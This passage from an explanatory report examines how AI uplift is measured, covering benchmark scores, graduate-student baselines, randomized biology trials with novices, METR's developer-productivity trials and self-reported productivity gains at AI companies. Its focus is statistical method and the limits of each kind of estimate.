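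An average score also doesn't show how dependable a model is. A model that always solved only the same 25 of the 70 problems would score 35.7%. A model with a 35.7% chance of solving each problem would have the same average, but it would get at least four out of five attempts right on only about 6% of the problems. A supervisor who knew which problems the first model could solve could use it for those, while the second would be wrong nearly two times out of three on every problem. Zhu and colleagues included a measure that counts a problem only if the model gets it right at least four times in five, and The Decoder reports that the launch models did far worse on it than on the average.

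Gemini's 9.1% on CritPt and Schwartz's second-year rating of Claude both date from late 2025, and both concern work for beginning graduate students. The two results are compatible because the working conditions differed. On CritPt the models worked alone and submitted an answer, while Claude had a professor reading its drafts and two other models checking its calculations. A real second-year student works under conditions much closer to Claude's, so a model with a low solo score on CritPt may still be useful to a supervisor. Even a perfect score would not show that a model works at the level of a second-year student, because the problems are fully specified and have known answers.

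### What a student baseline needs

The claim that CritPt is about as hard as a junior student's exercises rests on physicists' judgement. Comparing a model with students would require giving students the same problems, and their scores would depend heavily on how much time and help they had. A student might solve almost everything in her field if she had three weeks and a weekly meeting with her supervisor, but nothing if she had only an afternoon.

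The best-known doctoral baseline, now mainly of historical interest, comes from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions from 2023. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* gives scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Testing both groups was useful because it showed that the questions separate trained from untrained people even when the untrained can search. An evaluator could put an assisted novice's score straight into the formula for the gap closed. But answering exam questions belongs to the coursework stage of graduate school, and a model that beats 65% on GPQA may still fail at a second-year project.

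A baseline for research has to specify more, starting with who was recruited, because a doctoral student in string theory is a novice in biophysics. Of CritPt's 71 challenges, 25 are in condensed matter physics and only two are in biophysics, and 33 span more than one area, so deciding who counts as trained for a given problem takes some thought. The study should also report the students' year and department, and how they came to take part. Volunteers from a leading department who enjoy puzzles will set a higher baseline than a random sample of second-year students would.

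Students also need enough time, and the same tools as the system they are compared with. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, the experts had much less time per question than the novices. For research problems, recording each student's progress after, say, 5, 10 and 20 hours would help, since a model that beats students at 5 hours may lose to them at 20. GPT-5's score on CritPt more than doubled once it could run code and search the web, so comparing a model without tools to a student with algebra software and a library would understate the model's relative ability. Giving tools only to the model would overstate it.

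Supervision is the hardest condition to standardise. Students normally have some, and one remark from an advisor can save months, as the prompt about the factorization formula did for Claude. An experimenter could forbid help for students and models alike, which is simple but makes the students' situation unrealistic. The alternative is to give both the same amount, perhaps one hour with a supervisor per problem, and record every hint. Each supervisor would have to help some students and some models, so that differences between supervisors are not mistaken for differences between students and models.

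Pay affects how hard people try. A student on a flat fee may give up on a problem after an hour, and the study will then record a failure that is weak evidence of what the student can do. Hourly pay with a bonus for each correct answer keeps people working, but it is expensive. If three students attempt each of 70 problems for 20 hours, the experimenter must pay for 4,200 hours, or $210,000 at $50 an hour, plus bonuses and a supervisor's pay.

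Three students per problem is also not many, given how much students vary. Suppose five second-year students attempt a set of problems in their field and solve 10%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 80% of them. Their average is 34%. A model that solves 36% is slightly better than the average student, but it beats three of the five comfortably and doesn't come close to the best. The lower scores matter more for deciding whether to use the model in place of a struggling beginner, while the 80% matters more for judging whether it does expert-level work. A single figure for "the graduate student" hides both, so a baseline study should publish every student's result, or at least the quartiles. With only five students, it should also report that one different recruit could have changed the average a lot. Replacing the best student with another who solves 20% would lower it from 34% to 22%.

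### People who no longer work without AI

Even a careful baseline now has a problem that hardly existed in 2022, because many of the people an experimenter would recruit no longer work without AI. Schwartz wrote in March 2026 that he did all of his research with language models and had not compiled anything on the command line for months. If he repeated the C-parameter project alone now, he might need longer than the three to five months he estimated.

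Loss of practice makes uplift look larger than it is. Suppose an analysis took a researcher 10 hours in 2022 and takes her 5 hours with AI today, a speed-up of 2. If an experimenter asks her to do a similar analysis without AI today, it takes her 15 hours, because she is out of practice and has forgotten the syntax that an agent now writes for her. The speed-up now appears to be 3. That figure is a fair measure of how much she depends on the agent, since she would need 15 hours if it disappeared tomorrow. But it overstates what AI has added, because without AI she would have stayed in practice.

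The size of the effect is unclear. The evidence for it comes mainly from software engineers' descriptions of their own work, and other fields may have changed less. A related problem can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. METR reported in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were withholding some tasks from its study because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the study understates the gain. Both distortions can affect the same trial, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

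The graduate-student baseline may shift. Schwartz points out that students learn by doing fits, plots and debugging, work he was glad to hand to Claude. Students who start a doctorate now may hand it over too. If they do, second-year students in 2028 could be weaker without AI than those in 2022, and a model could "overtake the graduate student" without having improved.

One remedy is to use old measurements, from before people relied on AI. These cost little because the data has already been collected. But the tasks may be in the models' training data, and they may no longer resemble the work people do. Many are also now so easy for models that they can't be used to tell systems apart.

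Experimenters could instead look for people who have kept working without AI. Competitive programmers still practise that way, but their problems are short and don't much resemble professional projects. Scientists who have avoided AI are hard to find and may be unusual in other ways. Experimenters could also pay ordinary participants to work without AI for several weeks before the trial, to get them back into practice. That could easily cost more than the trial itself, and nobody knows how many weeks would be enough.

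Another approach drops the unassisted group and measures the gain from one generation of models to the next, by comparing people using the current model with similar people using its successor. Participants object less because nobody has to work without AI. Fifty one-hour tasks at $200 an hour cost $10,000 per model, or $30,000 if three people try each task. With 20-hour research tasks, the $30,000 would become $600,000. If two successive generations speed people up by factors of 1.3 and 1.2, the combined gain is 1.56. This holds only for a fixed set of tasks, and people change what they work on when a new model arrives. The measured gain may also be larger than people see in their ordinary work, because developers train new models on the kinds of task that are easy to specify and mark, and experimenters are likely to choose those tasks too.

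For non-experts, loss of practice matters less. The accountant never knew how to analyse skylark counts, so she has no ecological skill to lose, although she may have become worse at searching the web without AI. An experimenter could also give the same agent to novices and to trained researchers and compare their finished work. If the trained researchers do much better, their training adds something that the agent does not supply. If the two groups do equally well, the training adds nothing measurable on those tasks. This design avoids the unassisted baseline, but it can't give an uplift figure for either group, and it still needs enough trained researchers, with enough paid hours, for a useful comparison.

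## Trials with novices

Three studies in biology compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. On computer-based tests, the models more than tripled the novices' accuracy. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with models completed the main task slightly less often than those without. Both results came out in February 2026 and came from tests of much the same models.

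### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group could ask other people for help. Four people in the internet group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

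Participants received goals without instructions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid (pipetting), growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be success at all three of growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

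Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. Unlike the accountant, many of them would count as novices under OpenAI's definition. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100, so the results may not apply to the general public.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without.

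| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
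| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval in the table is compatible with no effect. The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This result deserves less weight than the one for all participants, because having a model may have affected who kept attending, which would make the two groups less comparable.

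Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran a post hoc analysis (one chosen after the trial) that pooled the five tasks in a single statistical model. The model treats the effects on different tasks as related, so each task's estimate also draws on data from the others. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The raw ratio for the core tasks has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the interval includes effects ranging from a reduction of about a quarter to a success rate more than two and a half times as high.

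They then divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few able people can put their group ahead on many steps at once. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that people with models tended to get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

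A panel of subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected much higher success rates, with 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models completing the core tasks. The 12% forecast is compatible with the result, since five successes among 76 people could come from a true rate as high as 14%. The 27% forecast is not, because four successes among 77 people imply a true rate below about 13%. The predicted difference of 15 percentage points is also well outside the table's interval for the difference, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval for the ratio.

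### How large an effect the trial could detect

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky people can change the result when so few finish. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

The power of a trial is the chance that it produces a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. For two groups of n people with true success rates p₀ and p₁, the observed difference varies by chance with a standard error of

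SE = √{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n}

With the usual 5% significance test, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that line four times in five, the true difference must be larger still, at about 2.8 standard errors. For 76 people per group and a base rate of 6.6%, the smallest p₁ that meets this condition is about 22%:

SE = √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 76] ≈ 0.055

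0.066 + 2.8 × 0.055 ≈ 0.22

The models would therefore have had to more than triple the completion rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which by this formula lowers the required completion rate to about 20%, although the exact test they used for small counts is somewhat stricter than the formula. They calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. From a base rate of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to completion rates of about 12% and 17%.

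If the models really multiplied the completion rate by 1.4, it would rise from 6.6% to about 9.4%. A trial of this size would detect that rise only about one time in ten, and a trial with 80% power would need roughly 1,500 people per group. Detecting even a doubling with the same power would require about 320 people per group.

The trial was large enough to detect very large effects. A fivefold rise, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example for safety trials, would have taken the completion rate to 33% and produced a significant result about 99 times in 100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. For models from mid-2025 and people like the participants, the trial is good evidence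 against a fivefold rise on the core tasks. It provides little evidence about whether the models raised the completion rate by half, or even doubled it.

The trial had too few participants because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, for which about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Results fell furthest short of the plan in cloning, where they had assumed success rates of 58.5% and 85.5% but the actual rates were 18% and 16%.

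### Biology at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found the rise in novices' accuracy, from about 5% to just over 17%, by running two different experiments. In one, ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered questions from six biology and general science tests over two months. They alternated between having models and having only the internet, in a fixed, non-randomized order. In the other, 47 people with technical backgrounds and some experience programming in Python worked on longer tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

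The ten people in the first experiment resemble the accountant more than the Boston students do. But six of the eight sets of results come from those ten people, and asking them more questions does not make them more representative. Because the same people alternated between working with and without a model, the two conditions did not differ in participants' ability, though they may have differed in effort. Participants knew when they had no model, earned the same hourly wage whether or not they answered correctly, and could stop once they felt they were making no progress. If some gave up sooner without a model, part of the measured gain came from motivation.

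Participants had an hour and a half per question on four of the tests, four to six hours on the other two, and five to 13 hours on the longer tasks. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The largest gain was on a coding task about DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 17% to 78%. Both groups scored zero on another coding task in the same set.

The exception was a six-part virology exercise, the longest task in the study. Novices averaged 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the published paper the exercise was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model, since participants no longer needed help finding the relevant research. But only about 15 people took part, so the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect.

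The assisted novices outscored the experts, who had less time, on three of the four tests that both groups took. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the assisted novices 25.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also put questions to the models directly, with no person involved. On four of the tests, the scores compare as follows.

| Test | Time limit for novices | Assisted novices | Models alone |
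|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular biology | 1.5 hours | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 1.5 hours | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields) | 4 hours | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying the best model's answers, if they had known which model was best. The novices clearly improved on the models on only one of the four tests, Humanity's Last Exam, and that result is fragile. The study used 18 questions from it, so 27.8% would correspond to five right answers. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using the test early.

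### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory each had two attempts at a three-day task of getting bacteria to produce a particular protein. All ten had the internet, and five of them, chosen at random, also had ChatGPT with the o1 model.

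Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without had completed it. A chemical test then detected the protein in the samples of three people with ChatGPT and two without.

The last comparison gives a difference of 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −32 to 60 points, calculated with the method that Hong and colleagues used for their differences. The study was too small to give a much clearer answer, because with five people per group, a standard exact test gives a significant result only if the groups differ by at least four people.

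A second problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that an expert offered help whenever participants in either group got stuck. The people without ChatGPT therefore had the internet and an expert on call, which is much more help than most novices have. If the experts helped people succeed who would otherwise have failed, the study understates what ChatGPT added to the internet alone.

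The pilot was more useful for observing how people worked with the model. In early sessions, participants used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, and its instructions often mentioned a red button on equipment that had none. The text version used in the final study seemed to avoid this error, but participants found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

### Why the results differ

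The gap between the two larger studies depends on the measure. Access to models raised the success rate by an average of 5 percentage points across the five laboratory tasks, and by 14 points in cell culture alone. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, it raised novices' accuracy by 12 points, from 5% to 17%. The studies differ more when the results are expressed as ratios. Accuracy in Zhang's study rose 3.4-fold, which is above the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task. Success in cell culture could not have risen 3.4-fold, because more than half the control group succeeded, but its odds ratio of about 1.8 is also well below the 3.9 implied by Zhang's results.

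A common explanation is that the models help with knowledge and reasoning but not with manual skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, concludes that the intellectual obstacles to this kind of biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Some of the laboratory evidence supports this. Both groups in the Boston trial named YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource, including any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like.

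The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. The largest gain was in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and on judging cells by eye. There was no gain in cloning, although much of its difficulty was in choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, which people do at a computer. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. The lack of gain in cloning was therefore at least partly due to the models' wrong answers, which better manual skill would not have fixed.

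The length of the work may explain why few people in either group finished the core tasks, but not why models made no difference to the total, since small gains on several steps should multiply. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who passed both cloning and virus production had completed the core tasks. Multiplying the ratios for those two tasks gives 0.85 × 1.54, or about 1.3. At that ratio, six or seven people with models would have finished. Only four did, but the difference could easily be chance. The six-part virology exercise was also long and showed no gain, but the supplied paper may be the reason.

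Longer tasks also give people without AI more time to learn. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices without models had 90 minutes for most questions, and their scores hardly improved as they worked. The Boston participants had eight weeks, and 55% of those without models taught themselves cell culture. Half of the people with models had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. Some of the benefit may therefore have been that people learned faster what many of them could have learned anyway, and the success rate after eight weeks would miss part of that benefit.

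The choice of models does not explain the contrast between the two larger studies. Both gave participants OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although few of Zhang's participants used Opus 4. As METR (2026) notes, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Boston participants with access to o3 still completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. The Los Alamos pilot used an older model, but its sample is too small to show whether that mattered.

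Participants' skill in using the models is harder to rule out as an explanation. Zhang's novices often scored lower than the models did alone, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Participants in Boston sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though the models could interpret photographs. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

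Heavier users of the models did not clearly do better at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success. The data are too uncertain to settle this. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit is still possible. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit of use.

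The two groups also differed in preparation. Everyone in the Boston trial had a four-hour introduction to language models, while some of Zhang's participants had experience evaluating them. Neither study assigned people to different amounts of training, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

The accuracy of the models' answers seems to explain the results better than whether the work was done on a computer or in a laboratory. Novices gained a lot on tests where the models were often right, and nothing measurable on cloning, where the models were often wrong. But cell culture needed physical skill as well as correct instructions, and many people with good advice still failed at it. Separating the effects of advice quality and manual skill would take a trial in which some novices receive instructions that experts have checked. The main obstacle would be manual skill if those novices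 also failed, and the quality of the advice if they succeeded.

### Chat assistance and agents

In all three studies, participants mainly used the models as advisers. The Boston participants typed questions, read the replies and did the work themselves. Zhang and colleagues also provided Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web in many steps and writes a report. Participants used it on 37.5% of the tasks for which they had models. The Los Alamos researchers encouraged the ChatGPT group to use a similar feature. Both features are limited agents because, unlike the accountant's agent, they gather information but leave participants to act on what they find.

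An agent could change the results most on computer-based work. In the cloning task, an agent with access to standard sequence software could have checked a proposed set of DNA fragments against the target before the participant requested them. Hong and colleagues mention that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. Such a system might have raised the cloning success rate, but participants would still have had to do the laboratory work by hand.

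That limit would matter less if someone else did the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* proposes a trial in which novices use AI to design an experiment, and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. If the designs were correct, the result could be closer to Zhang's than to Hong's.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, cites these two studies to argue that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work, although the models in both studies date from 2025. The review also reports that agents outperformed the median human expert on designing DNA fragments and on laboratory automation. The agents worked alone on those tasks, and novices using them might score lower than the agents did, as happened with the best model on the molecular biology test.

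As in most tests, participants in the trials did not choose the research problem, and in the laboratory studies the researchers also supplied the equipment and materials. No participant had to decide whether an unexpected result was real. The coding tasks are the closest to the accountant's project, because participants worked entirely on a computer and handed in a finished product. On the task with the largest gain, the average score with models was 78%, but those participants already knew how to program, and there was an existing marking scheme for their answers.

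## Measurements with skilled researchers

The measurements of skilled workers below come from programming and AI research, which are convenient to study because the work happens on a computer and software can often check the result. The estimates range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain in productivity, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

### Random assignment of tasks

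In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Each developer listed tasks that their own project needed, such as bug fixes, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. The 246 tasks took about two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

Since each developer did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. Differences between tasks are a bigger problem, because one job may take ten times as long as another. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, METR's later trial dealt with this by having developers forecast, before the random assignment, how long each task would take without AI. The analysis then fits an equation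 of this form:

log(actual time) = a + b · log(forecast time) + c · (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not)

The forecast accounts for much of the difference in time between a small bug and a large feature, and c measures how AI changes that time. Because the equation uses logarithms, c can be converted to a percentage change. A value of 0.174 means that tasks took 19% longer with AI, since e^0.174 ≈ 1.19.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. Even for its own time, it is weak evidence about other kinds of programmer. The interval accounts for chance in a trial of this kind with these developers, but the true effect may differ in other groups. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect varies between settings as much as it does in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeat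 trials with the same AI tools could have found anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The probability of a slowdown was still between 66% and 79%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table converts each change in time into a speed-up, where values below 1 mean that AI slowed people down.

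| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR (2026) published these results in February 2026 with a warning that they were unreliable. Some developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others took part but held back the tasks they most wanted AI for (the 30% to 50% mentioned earlier). One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

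Such choices can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has eight small tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two large ones that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten tasks together take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a speed-up of about 3. If she submits only the eight small tasks, the trial will measure a speed-up of 1.1.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers lost less money by refusing. Some were less likely to finish a task once they learned they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up mainly on long tasks, the recorded times without AI would be too short, and the trial would again understate the speed-up.

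Task times were also hard to measure, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. The work itself could differ too, since some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would deter even more of the keenest AI users and make the results less precise. METR also considered shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks that everyone has to do.

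### Comparing two models on a fixed task

In November 2026, METR tried a fixed task in a study that did not require anyone to work without AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tuned a model, which means it gave an already trained model further training.

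People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR describes the study as a pilot and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research posts.

Under this design, nobody has to work without AI. Everyone also does the same task, so people can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best.

The pilot can't measure uplift over working without AI because it compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast as they would have been without AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 made them 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, Fable 5 made them about 1.5 times as fast.

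The 1.8 also depends on how quickly people were still improving the program near the end, because when progress slows down, a small difference in quality can look like a large saving in time. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the program's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours, and people with Fable 5 do the same in 4.4 hours. If people with Opus 4.6 are still at 30 minutes after 4.4 hours, the program made with Fable 5 takes a third less time at that point. If they have already reached 21 minutes, the program made with Fable 5 is only about 5% faster, even though the speed-up is still 1.8.

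The task was also well suited to AI. Participants had a single number to improve and could measure it after each change, so they soon knew when the model's suggestion had failed. A project with an uncertain goal or slow feedback might benefit less from the same change of model. The recorded times include only people's active work, not how long the agents ran, and the cost of running the agents was not part of this measure.

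### What researchers say about their own productivity

Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper. The 349 technical workers in METR's survey gave a median estimate that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and they expected the gain to grow. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR got this figure from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system.

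The figure had risen quickly. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half as much. *wunan's Shortform* records that in November 2025 Anthropic reported a median estimate of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5. Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments wunan reposted, suspected that even those estimates were inflated.

The best reason for such suspicion comes from METR's 2025 developer trial, which compared how much time developers thought AI saved them with how long they took. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. A 20% cut is a speed-up of 1.25 and the measured speed-up was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If METR's survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, the true median would be between 0.9 and 1.3, rather than 1.4 to 2.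 A different group using better tools may not make the same error, but the calculation shows that the error could be as large as the gain itself.

The twelvefold figure is also hard to believe for the work people did before AI. They could do that same mix of work 12 times as fast only if the parts AI doesn't speed up used to take less than a twelfth of their time, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes of a 40-hour week. Meetings alone could take longer than that. People were more likely thinking of the work they do now, which corresponds to METR's measure of uplift on new tasks.

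Individual reports can also differ widely from the average. If eight out of ten people report a factor of 3, one reports 20 and one reports 76, the mean is 12 but the median is 3. The people who use the most capable internal model may also be those whose work suits it best.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of its staff. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and said that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

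*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power.

If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each person's work is worth 10 / 6, or about 1.7, times as much. This assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size. If each of the last four people contributes less than each of the first six, the gain is smaller. The answers are still opinions, but people may find it easier to imagine losing four colleagues than to imagine how productive they would have been without AI. The result is close to the range in METR's survey and far below 12, although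 the company and the question were different.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can also look at the records their agents leave. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

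Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% at writing software for running finished models. According to iXBT, they succeeded on 72% of technical questions and 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models.

These figures measure how often agents succeed at the tasks people give them. How much time a researcher gains also depends on how long she spends explaining the task and checking the result. Suppose a task takes her T hours by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and explaining and checking take c hours. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, her expected time is

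c + (1 − p)T

On a three-hour task, with October's success rate of 46% and 20 minutes of explaining and checking, the researcher would spend about 1.95 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.5. At March's success rate of 23%, the speed-up would have been 1.1. If explaining and checking take an hour and a half, she saves no time even at October's rate. Checking may well take that long for some tasks, since TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

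The formula also assumes that she notices every failure and does nothing else while an agent works. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Someone who can supervise four agents may gain more than the formula implies, provided that checking all of their work doesn't take up the whole day.

The rise since March may not be entirely due to better models, either. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If staff had given agents only the type of task with the lowest success rate (25%) in March, and by October 39% of the tasks were of the type with the highest (79%), the overall rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the models. But staff may equally have moved on to harder tasks as the models improved, in which case the rise would understate the progress.

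Spending and agent time are also possible measures, but they track input rather than results. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. The top tenth of users each used around $23,000 or more a day. Agent time per researcher grew elevenfold, from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days per working day. A researcher with that much agent work could be getting nearly six days' worth of results each day, or mostly failed attempts. OpenAI does not treat the increase in measurable activity as proof of faster scientific progress.

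In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Between June and October, the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly inside OpenAI than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. He attributes the gap partly to benchmark designers needing tasks that a computer can mark, which tend to be tidier than real work. This is a good reason not to infer a researcher's speed-up from a benchmark, though agents that often fail at long tasks can still save people a lot of time on short ones.

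In a February 2026 note for METR, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 session records of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether such records could replace a trial. She presents the approach as a way to find an upper limit on the gain from using AI. One reason for caution is that such records include work people took on only because AI had made it quick.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

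METR's assessment of Anthropic starts from the models the company's research produces. During an 11-week investigation, METR studied internal data and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The main public result uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

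The estimate was about 1.7 before it included the most recent unreleased models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes METR at length. METR's overall judgement is less precise than the statistical interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

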